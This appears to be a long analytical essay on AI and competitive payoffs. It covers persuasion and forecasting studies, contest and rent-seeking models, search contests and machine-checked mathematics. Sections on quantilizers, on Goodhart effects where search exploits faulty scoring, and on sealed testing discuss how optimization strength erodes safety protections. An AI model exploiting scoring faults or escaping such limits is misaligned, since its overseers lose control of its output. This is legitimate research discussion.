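*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters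 moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters' own pace, the difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second.

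These results don't contradict the prediction as worded, because agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's own interest. The donation experiment comes closer, but people who give to charity usually think the money is well spent. *ai is not normal technology* had already called the prediction false, partly because GPT-4 had out-persuaded people in most one-on-one debates, but that evidence doesn't show people acting against their own interest either. The results do contradict the broader idea that skilled persuaders are near a ceiling. If there is a ceiling, it seems to apply to what a persuader can do in a short message typed at human speed, and a machine gets past it by supplying more information.

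The AI systems won in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the result could be measured immediately afterwards. A campaign or a charity could buy that advantage one conversation at a time from an agent with a fixed task, much as Barak and Edelman would expect.

### Forecasting

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said that its professional forecasters still beat AI models and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup's questions ranged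 from the price of oil to restrictions on data centres.

This comes closer to contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor, but doesn't yet. It shows only parity, the cup covered much more than geopolitics, and its entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters and don't necessarily work in teams. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournament wins as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests. A clear and repeated lead over teams of superforecasters on geopolitical questions would contradict the prediction.

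Parity with the best human forecasters also doesn't show whether AI systems will stop improving near that level or pass it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that they aren't close to their limit, partly because some of their faults are simple, such as failing to read certain web pages. The room for improvement also varies by subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard to predict, so a small edge in sports is weak evidence about forecasting elsewhere.

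Older evidence suggests that skill can extend the forecasting horizon a long way. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This fivefold difference between people is evidence against a fixed limit just beyond ordinary ability. But Metaculus Cup forecasts extend only about four months ahead, and competent AI forecasters are too new to have been tested rigorously over years.

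Strategy also requires forecasting what would happen if a company or government took a particular action, which the cup doesn't test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

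## The case that gains cancel when every rival has the same AI

Grace's argument and Barak and Edelman's both concern one buyer at a time, while a third position also takes the buyer's rivals into account. If a payoff looks convex only because it is a prize for rank, and every competitor gets the same AI, they may all work harder and still finish in the same order for the same prize.

In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Frank and Cook apply this reasoning to markets that pay for relative performance and give most of the money to a few people at the top. Competitors in these markets invest to get ahead, but their investments offset each other. If every sprinter takes the same steroid, the order of finish may not change, though they all pay for the drug and risk their health. AI systems might do work that is partly like this, such as racing to trade first on news, fighting lawsuits, and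 searching the same software for flaws as attackers and defenders.

### What rivals spend on a fixed prize

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If a rival makes effort x, the others together make effort Y, the prize is V and each unit of effort costs c, the rival's expected payoff is

V·x/(x + Y) − c·x.

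One more unit of effort adds V·Y/(x + Y)² to the expected prize. That amount falls as x grows, so the rival stops where it equals c. With n equal rivals, x + Y is nx and Y is (n − 1)x, which gives

x = (n − 1)V/(n²c).

Multiplying by the cost and by the number of rivals gives total spending of (n − 1)V/n. This is half the prize with two rivals and 90% of it with ten. Economists call such spending rent dissipation, because the contestants use up the prize by competing for it.

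The unit cost c appears in the formula for effort but not in the formula for spending. If AI halves the cost of effort for everyone, each contestant makes twice the effort for the same money and has the same chance of winning. Spending and chances of winning also stay the same if AI makes everyone's effort twice as productive. In the general version of the model that *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses, each contestant has its own rule for turning effort into a chance of winning, so AI could change either that rule or the cost of effort.

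By making it easier to compete, AI can also attract more rivals, who together spend a larger share of the prize's value on competing. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, competition rose sharply on Kaggle, which runs data-science contests, and on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.

### Why a firm adopts AI that brings it no lasting gain

Suppose firms A and B compete for a prize of $36 million, and an AI system would halve the cost of effort. When costs differ, the two stopping conditions are V·x_B/(x_A + x_B)² = c_A and V·x_A/(x_A + x_B)² = c_B. Dividing one by the other shows that efforts are inversely proportional to costs. A's chance of winning is therefore c_B/(c_A + c_B), and its net gain is V times the square of that chance.

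| Who has the AI | A's net gain ($m) | B's net gain ($m) | Total spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Only A | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Both firms | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Each firm starts with V/4, where V is the prize. When A adopts the AI, A gets 4V/9 and B gets V/9. When B follows, both return to V/4. Neither firm ends up better off than it started, but each does better with the AI whether or not its rival has it.

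The firms can even end up worse off than before the AI existed, when each netted $9 million. If the AI supplier charges each of them $4.9 million, both still buy, since a firm nets $4.1 million if both buy and $4 million if it declines while its rival buys. With three firms, the penalty for declining is harsher. If two halve their costs, the third does best by leaving the contest.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of the market for research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes. Each person has good reason to adopt AI, but competition removes the gains, and everyone needs a stronger record to keep the same relative standing. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes similar pressure in contests where teams race to solve computer-security puzzles. The community's recurring worries include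 that play is increasingly AI against AI and that anyone who wants to win must use the strongest paid model. This is evidence of what competitors fear, but it doesn't measure how much a better model improves a team's rank.

Firms therefore still face pressure to have a better or cheaper agent, but not one without a spending limit. Suppose neither firm has the AI and B spends its usual $9 million. If A's agent spends $18 million instead of $9 million, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, but its net gain falls from $9 million to $6 million. Although the winner takes everything, the payoff in this contest is concave in effort.

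### When the best entry always wins

The Tullock contest leaves a lot to luck, since a rival that makes half as much effort as its opponent still wins a third of the time. A more general version raises each rival's effort to a power R before computing the shares, so a higher R leaves less to luck. Total spending by n equal rivals for a prize worth V is then R(n − 1)V/n, which exceeds the prize when R is above n/(n − 1). *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* recounts that Tullock inferred rivals would overspend, while Richard Posner argued that free entry would make total spending exactly equal the value of the prize. Tullock's inference is flawed because rivals who expected to lose money would stay out, so the formula no longer describes their behavior above that value of R.

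In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest effort always wins, and every contestant pays for its effort. As with the entries of quality 10.1 and 10.0, two equal rivals can't settle on fixed amounts, so each chooses its spending at random, with every amount from zero to the full prize equally likely. A firm that spends $9 million on a $36 million prize then wins a quarter of the time, so its expected prize is $9 million, exactly what it spent. Both firms expect zero profit, and together they spend an average of $36 million, the full value of the prize.

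If A alone halves its costs, it nets $18 million on average, according to the formulas for unequal bidders in Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying*. B still nets nothing, and wins a quarter of the time instead of half. If B then buys the same AI, both net nothing again. So B has no reason to pay to catch up, while A would pay up to $18 million to be the only one with the AI. A firm is therefore under pressure to match a rival only if luck still affects who wins. If it doesn't, firms gain only from a lead, and a firm that can't get one loses nothing by leaving the contest.

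Inequality between rivals helps explain why real contests often look less wasteful than the model with equal rivals. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, argue that when contenders value a political prize differently, those who value it least stay out, so few compete and they spend little relative to the prize. Contestants also spend less when a contest has several rounds, because those who fall behind get discouraged and the leader can then reduce effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort in such contests never uses up the whole prize, however long they last. But giving every rival the same AI removes some of the inequality that held spending down. In the example, total spending is $18 million when only A has the AI and $36 million when both do.

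### Contests between searchers

AI agents often compete by making many attempts and submitting the best. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies this case. Each of N players draws results at random, at a cost of c per draw, and may stop at any time. The best accepted result wins a fixed prize W. In equilibrium, each player accepts a result only if it falls in the top Nc/W of the distribution. A result exactly at that cut-off would lose to every rival's entry, so stopping there is worth nothing. The player is indifferent at the cut-off between stopping and continuing, so continuing is worth nothing too.

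Suppose four players compete for a $1 million prize and each draw costs $1,000. Each player keeps drawing until they get a result in the top 0.4%, which takes 250 draws and $250,000 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. If the cost falls to $100 per draw, each keeps drawing until they get a result in the top 0.04%, which takes 2,500 draws on average, and total spending is still $1 million.

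When the prize is fixed, the number of draws doesn't depend on how heavy the tail is, because only the order of the entries matters. A heavy tail does give a firm a strong reason to keep searching if it searches alone and earns in proportion to its best result, as in the example of the 100 projects.

Players keep some profit if each can make only a limited number of draws, or if each firm runs many searchers and sets one stopping rule for all of them. Two firms with 100 searchers each would both keep about 25% of the prize, almost exactly what two rivals in a Tullock contest keep. Ozdenoren and Erkurt explain that a firm asks each searcher to search less because it pays for all of them. Such a firm's best stopping rule limits how much each agent searches.

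### Agents that won't concede

In some contests, a player gains by refusing to stop. In a live all-pay auction, two players take turns raising a bid and both pay what they last bid. Suppose the prize is 100 points and a player has bid 95 against a rival's 100. Conceding loses 95, while winning with a bid of 105 loses only 5. The rival then faces the same choice. A player known never to concede has an advantage, because a rival who understands this has no reason to start bidding. A firm could therefore want an agent with no bidding limit, and want its competitors to know about it. If two firms use such agents, the bidding ends only when one of them runs out of money.

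*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,395 people played 30 rounds of this type of auction against another person or an AI agent. The typical pair's average closing price was 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the value of the prize. Playing against an AI agent lowered the median price by about 9 points, yet both players ended with a profit in only 5.1% of the pairs that included an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. People sometimes took turns winning at low prices. The agents had seen little of this behaviour, because they had learned from 206 human pairs and both players had finished ahead in only 28 of them.

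Ferraz and Houf also varied what they told people about the opponent. With the real opponent held fixed, telling people that they might face an AI trained to play optimally lowered the median price by 8.8 points, while telling them that they faced or might face a human raised it by 6.7 points. An exploratory analysis suggests that expecting an optimizing machine did not deter people into conceding sooner, since they were about as likely as others to respond when behind. They did raise their own bids less often when already ahead.

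These agents were small networks built for the auction, and there is less evidence on language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies of other strategic games, found that language models mostly behaved more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people did. In May 2026 it reported no published comparison of language models and people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

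### Caps, agreements and useful contests

Che and Gale show that capping effort can raise total spending instead of reducing it. Suppose two lobbyists compete in an all-pay auction for a prize that one values at $10 million and the other at $6 million. Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist wins 70% of the time and they spend $4.8 million in total, on average. With a cap of $2.9 million each, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid the weaker one, who therefore bids more aggressively. Both spend the maximum, total spending rises to $5.8 million, and each wins half the time.

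In this example, any cap between $2.4 million and $3 million raises spending, and a lower cap reduces it. The range shrinks as the rivals become more alike and disappears when they are equal. Two lobbyists who each value the prize at $6 million would spend $6 million in total without a cap, and $4 million with a cap of $2 million each. Caps should therefore work best where every rival has the same AI. They also have to apply to something an enforcer can measure. Che and Gale note that donors get around limits on political contributions by giving indirectly, and firms could find similar ways around a limit on computing.

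*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that rivals would agree to spend less. Suppose two rivals can let a common mediator decide for them, but either may refuse and act alone. If the contest has an equilibrium in which either rival would do worse by changing its strategy alone, that equilibrium is the only arrangement both would accept, so their spending stays the same. The equal Tullock contest has such an equilibrium.

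A truce between rivals is more plausible in repeated contests, because a rival can punish a breach in the next round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents that repeatedly bid against each other reduced their bids together and settled near the best joint outcome. But the agents were following instructions to signal cooperation with low bids and punish exploitation with high ones. The experiment shows that such agents can carry out a truce, but it provides little evidence on whether firms would order one. Competition law may also forbid such a truce.

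Organizers can change the rules instead. The encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* mentions steroid bans and progressive income taxes as forms of "positional arms control". Participants in capture-the-flag competitions have discussed banning AI at the finals, compulsory disclosure, and a separate category for teams that want to compete on computing power. Organizers overwhelmed by entries can select a shortlist. *When Everyone Can Submit* warns that a smaller final may make each finalist work harder but can lower total performance because fewer people contribute.

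How a market pays can matter more than how many compete. *The Wealth of Agents* (Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) models AI developers whose agents win users' requests by Tullock's rule. If developers earn according to their share of the traffic, they all build the same kind of general-purpose agent at different scales. If the system divides requests into subtasks and pays developers for what they add to the result, there is an equilibrium in which they specialize. In an experiment with simulated developers, specialized agents scored at most 35% alone on a test of general assistance but 70% together. The best system from a single developer scored 67% at more than twice the cost. On a narrower test of web searches, combining agents cost more and worked less well.

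Whether the effort is wasted also depends on what it produces. In the search contest with four players, cutting the cost of a draw tenfold leaves the players no richer but gives the sponsor a better winning entry. If the value of results follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, that entry is worth about 4.6 times as much for the same $1 million. Extra lobbying might produce nothing comparable. Ozdenoren and Erkurt calculate that a sponsor whose contestants can search without limit should invite only two of them. When each contestant can make only a few attempts and the distribution of values has a heavy enough tail, the sponsor does better with more of them.

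Extra effort with AI may also raise contestants' scores without improving the work the sponsor receives. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), another contest model, separates creative effort from "mechanistic" effort, such as running analyses until one gives a significant result, and assumes that AI makes mechanistic effort more productive.

Gains cancel least where a better result earns a larger prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that AI laboratories and drug companies differ from the players in their model, because a firm's earnings depend on how good its discovery is and several firms can profit at once. For example, two companies that find better drugs for different diseases do not reduce each other's earnings.

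## The case that wide search with a good filter is enough

A firm that earns more for a better result, as a drug company does, has good reason to look for extreme results. A fourth position holds that it can find them by generate-and-filter search, producing many candidates, scoring them with a test and keeping the best. The generator can be modest, and it needs no goal beyond producing the next candidate. The result is extreme because the search is wide, so the firm doesn't need an agent that pursues profit or discovery without end. The 100 agents with one project each in the earlier example carried out this kind of search.

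### Services in place of an agent

Drexler (2019) gives the fullest statement of this position in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, such as translation or circuit design, that together could do whatever a single general agent could. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In engineering, some systems would propose designs and others would screen and compare them. No component would have the job of improving itself or steering the world towards a preferred state. Drexler adds that off-task activity wastes resources, so developers who select for performance would tend to remove it.

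He also argues that competition gives firms little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one from a short menu. People can also approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses. He concedes that speed favours direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading.

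Two objections to Drexler's argument have force. The first is that he wrote before one general model could do thousands of different tasks, and developers now sell such models instead of training a system for each service. That changes less than it seems to, because a firm can use the same model to generate candidates in one session and criticize them in another. The second is that some buyers just want more money and would pay for an agent that takes over the whole job of earning it. Choosing and combining services is work, and Drexler gives these buyers little reason to keep doing it themselves.

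### The best of many draws

The gain from a wide search depends on the tail of the distribution of results. If results follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected best of n independent draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n. If they follow a Pareto distribution (a pure power law) with a tail exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the expected best is about 1.77·√n.

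| Draws | Best result, exponential | Best result, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 177 |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 doesn't quite double the best exponential result, but it multiplies the best Pareto result by ten.

Draws cost money, so the searcher also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose each draw costs c, and the best result so far is z. One more draw X is expected to add E[max(X − z, 0)], which falls as z rises. The reservation value is the z that solves

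E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

While the best result so far is below the reservation value, another draw is worth more than it costs, so the searcher should continue. Once the best result is above that value, another draw loses money on average. The best result can only go up, so every later draw would lose money too, and the searcher should stop. John McCall applied this rule to job seekers in 1970, and in 1979 Martin Weitzman extended it to options with different costs and prospects. In his version, the searcher works out a reservation value for each option, tries the options from the highest value down, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation value of every untried option.

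For the exponential distribution, the expected gain is e^(−z), so the reservation value is ln(1/c). For the Pareto distribution, the expected gain is 1/z, so the reservation value is 1/c.

| Distribution | Cost per draw | Target | Average draws | Average spending | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Exponential | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 |
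| Pareto | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Pareto | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In every row, the average result minus the average spending equals the target, so a limited agent that stops at the target earns its owner as much as any agent could. Cheaper draws raise the target but don't remove it. With the heavy tail, however, a tenfold fall in the cost of a draw makes the owner spend ten times as much and search a hundred times as widely.

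This result assumes that draws are independent and that the searcher knows the distribution. If the searcher is unsure of the distribution, a surprisingly good draw may be a sign that better ones exist, in which case the target should rise during the search. The rule also fails when the tail exponent is 1 or less, because the expected gain from another draw is then infinite, however good the best result so far. Only an outside limit, such as the size of the market, can then end the search.

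### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent designed to optimize less. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. The abstract of her paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, describes a hypothetical agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans a firm's own analysts would write. It ranks these by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, each plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before. Suppose one analyst's plan in a million would crash the market, and that this plan also has the highest expected profit. A maximizer would always choose it, while a quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 tries. More generally,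 expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the firm picked one of the analysts' plans at random. This bound holds even if nobody can recognize the harmful plans.

Keeping the best of n draws gives the same kind of protection. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Choosing the best of 100 draws therefore has the same bound as a 1% quantilizer. It also does almost as well, scoring 5.2 against the quantilizer's 5.6 in the exponential case and 18 against 20 in the Pareto case.

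Caution reduces the average result more when tails are heavy. If the owner narrows the choice from the top 1% to the top 0.01%, the average result rises from 5.6 to 10.2 in the exponential case and from 20 to 200 in the Pareto case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimize less strongly would significantly reduce their performance and wouldn't be a cost-effective safety measure. These figures support that prediction for heavy-tailed domains.

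The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. Developers train a language model partly to score well on tests, so its ordinary output already contains some of the optimization that a quantilizer is supposed to limit. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), it is also an open question how to set the cut-off as an agent learns about its environment. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem too.

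### Repeated sampling and program search

The simplest generate-and-filter search consists of sampling many answers to the same question from a language model. When Brown, Juravsky and colleagues did this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as they took more samples. Where a program could check the answers, as with software tests and formal proofs, they could solve more problems just by sampling more. Elsewhere, the difficulty became picking out the correct answer.

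Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained the shape of that rise. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across many problems, the share still unsolved falls much more slowly, because the problems that remain are the ones with tiny chances of success. If the chance of success on a single attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If a large group of problems has almost no chance of being solved, the share levels off well above zero.

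Other systems build new candidates from the best old ones. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, had a language model write short programs, ran and scored them, and put the better ones into the next prompt. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses the same loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's two parts as a generator, which alters the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's applications include data-centre scheduling, hardware circuits and the low-level code that multiplies matrices. Small improvements in these areas are worth a great deal because firms use the results so often, and a computer can measure the improvements.

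The generator doesn't have to be exceptional. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve matched or beat its published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. But the evaluator takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions, after which it searched on its own.

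### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has the best filter available. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every logical step, so a generator can be wrong thousands of times with little harm. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 statements taken from Paul Erdős's open problems, at a few hundred dollars each. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

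That agent used an elaborate evolutionary search. A proof either passes or fails, so there are no intermediate scores to guide evolution, and the researchers had a cheaper model rank unfinished proofs by plausibility. Yet a basic agent, run as several independent copies with no shared memory, later solved the same 9 problems, though it cost more on the harder ones. Simple agents did better on the integer sequences. In *OEIS Open* (2026), they resolved 22% to 30% of the 492 conjectures with a limit of $50 per conjecture, at an average cost of $6 to $10 per success.

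In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a harder test from the research organization Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 and the other four models none. The experimenters then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets.

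| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Schaeffer and colleagues described this pattern. Repeated attempts were wasteful on two problems, useful on three, and fruitless on the rest. If each of the 172 failed attempts had even a 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail was only 3%. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the next three problems cost nearly $70,000 each. Most of the money produced no solutions, though the value of a famous proof could still justify the cost.

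A better generator can matter more than additional draws. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 100 research conjectures that people had already proved informally, the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 64 at about $5 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 problems on Bloom's harder list. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those proofs came from a different system with its own budget, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a wider search.

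### When the filter is wrong

Without a formal check, most of what a search finds can be worthless. Google DeepMind ran a sweep of Erdős problems using proofs in ordinary language, and experts who graded 200 candidates judged only 6.5% meaningfully correct (*LeanMarathon*, 2026). The sweep covered 700 conjectures and produced 13 hits, some of which were solutions the system had found in the literature (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

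A formal check can also pass the right proof of the wrong statement. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which is a proven theorem, because the formal version had left out a hypothesis. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported nine statements as solved, covering seven of Erdős's problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. A strict filter can also take a lot of work to apply. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof from an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. And a formal check doesn't show whether a result is important. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research mathematics.

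Outside mathematics, the filter's scores usually contain some error. Suppose the true value of a candidate follows a standard normal distribution, and the test measures it perfectly except for one candidate in 1,000, whose score is raised by a random amount between 100 and 1,000 points because of a fault. The faulty candidates are no better on average than the rest, but any one of them will outscore every candidate that was measured correctly.

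| Candidates tested | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 |

The winner's value peaks at about 130 candidates. Beyond that, further search makes the result worse even if testing is free, because it mostly finds candidates that score well through faults in the test. A buyer with this filter should want a limited search, whatever the shape of the payoff.

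*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) proves a more general version for training that rewards a model's score while penalizing departures from a base model. If the error in the score has a light tail, relaxing the penalty keeps improving true value. If the error has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base model. The scoring models measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring for today's systems but is little evidence about scores in other domains, such as finance. A heavy tail in true value works in the buyer's favour, since a huge real success can stand out above ordinary errors. The result therefore depends on which of the two tails is heavier. In drug discovery, much depends on a test's predictive validity, its correlation with the outcome that matters.

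### Steps that build on one another

Independent tries also do badly when a result requires a chain of successes. If a task has ten steps and a generator gets each right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries. If a test can check each step, the generator needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Wide search on such tasks therefore depends on tests for partial results, which may not exist for a business strategy or a long research programme.

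An agent that learns from its failures can replace some of the missing tests. Moalla and colleagues built a loop in which a model edits one Lean file, gets compiler errors after every change, and periodically writes itself a summary of what has worked. On five open Erdős problems, single long attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, counting failures. Matching that rate with groups of three shorter attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. All the systems in the comparison had solved each of the five problems at least once, so the percentages don't show how well either approach would work on harder problems.

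Persistence also mattered. The instructions told the model not to give up just because a problem was open, and a failed check started another round. On six of these problems, one attempt with detailed instructions like these did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. So even with an excellent filter, the best search looked more like a persistent agent than many quick guesses. That agent still had a fixed theorem to prove and a spending limit, and it stopped when the checker accepted a proof.

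### Rivals who search further

A firm that searches alone can stop at its own reservation value. If the firm with the better result takes the whole market, it also has to consider how far its rival searches. Suppose each draw costs the firm 0.01 and its rival 0.001, and both use the targets from the earlier table. In the exponential case, the firm's result exceeds the rival's target of 6.9 only 10% of the time. When it does, the firm has an even chance of having the better result, so it wins 5% of the time. In the Pareto case, it wins 0.5% of the time.

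The firm would respond by making draws cheaper, raising its target or changing markets. None of these requires an agent without a target, and every player had a cut-off in the search contests that Ozdenoren and Erkurt analysed. But rivalry pushes targets up, and a very high target can bring back the problems of a maximizer.

### Whether heavy selection is maximization

As the number of draws grows, the best of n approaches the best candidate the generator can produce, and the quantilizer's protection fades. Suppose a generator produces a disastrous plan once in a million draws, the test always scores that plan above any target, and the other plans follow the Pareto distribution in the earlier table. If each draw costs 0.01, about one accepted plan in 100 is disastrous. If the cost falls to 0.001, the searcher raises the target to 1,000, which ordinary plans reach only once in a million draws,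 so half of the accepted plans are disastrous. The cheaper search is more dangerous even though the agent's goal is the same.

Selecting in rounds weakens the protection faster than selecting once. Keeping the best of 1,000 independent draws makes any candidate at most 1,000 times as likely as before. Ten rounds of choosing the best of 100 also take 1,000 draws, but each round builds on the last winner, so the bounds multiply to 100¹⁰, which is too large to offer any protection. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve select in rounds. They may behave well, but the quantilizer argument gives no reason to expect it.

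Even heavy selection can differ from a maximizing agent, because candidates can sometimes be tested before anyone acts on them. Adamczewski and Bloom had each proof checked in a sealed container that accepted only the submitted Lean file, so a bad candidate could do nothing worse than fail. Trading strategies and negotiating tactics can be tested this way only if a simulation is good enough to stand in for the market or the other party. Otherwise, the buyer has to use each candidate to test it, and every test is an action in the world. Wide search can replace an open-ended agent most safely where testing a candidate doesn't require acting on it.

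## Are top earners paid for quality or for rank?

In most of the domains with supposedly convex payoffs, outsiders can't see what good work is worth. For top talent, they can at least see pay, because listed companies in the United States publish what they pay their chief executives and newspapers report what stars earn. But pay can rise steeply with talent even when the value of the work to each buyer does not, so the huge gaps in pay don't show that the best work is worth far more than work that is nearly as good.

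### Small gaps and large audiences

In Rosen's 1981 model of superstars, several lesser performers can't fully replace a star, and a star can serve a whole market at little extra cost, as a singer can with recordings.

Suppose each listener would pay up to $10.20 to hear the best singer and $10 to hear the next best. If both fill halls with 1,000 seats, the best singer can charge 20 cents more than her rival, so she earns $200 more a night. Now suppose both sell recordings to the same 10 million listeners, each of whom wants only one, and copies cost nothing to make. The singers undercut each other until the second one earns nothing, and the best one still gets 20 cents from every listener, or $2 million. The difference in quality is worth 20 cents to each listener in both cases, but the best singer now earns that from 10 million listeners instead of 1,000.

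Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, warns that this result may not be general. Small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in income, and a few sellers can earn most of the income even in markets without Rosen's conditions. So large incomes at the top can reflect either large or small differences in quality, and an observer can't tell which from the incomes alone.

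### Chief executives

A chief executive can't sell recordings, but her decisions affect the whole company. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), built a model in which a manager with talent T raises the value S of a company by the fraction C·T, where C is a constant. The company picks the manager who maximizes

S + C·S·T − W(T),

where W(T) is the salary that a manager with talent T can command. For any one company, value is a straight line in talent, because the second unit of talent adds as much as the first. But a unit of talent adds 100 times as much at a company 100 times as large, so larger companies outbid smaller ones and the best manager goes to the largest company.

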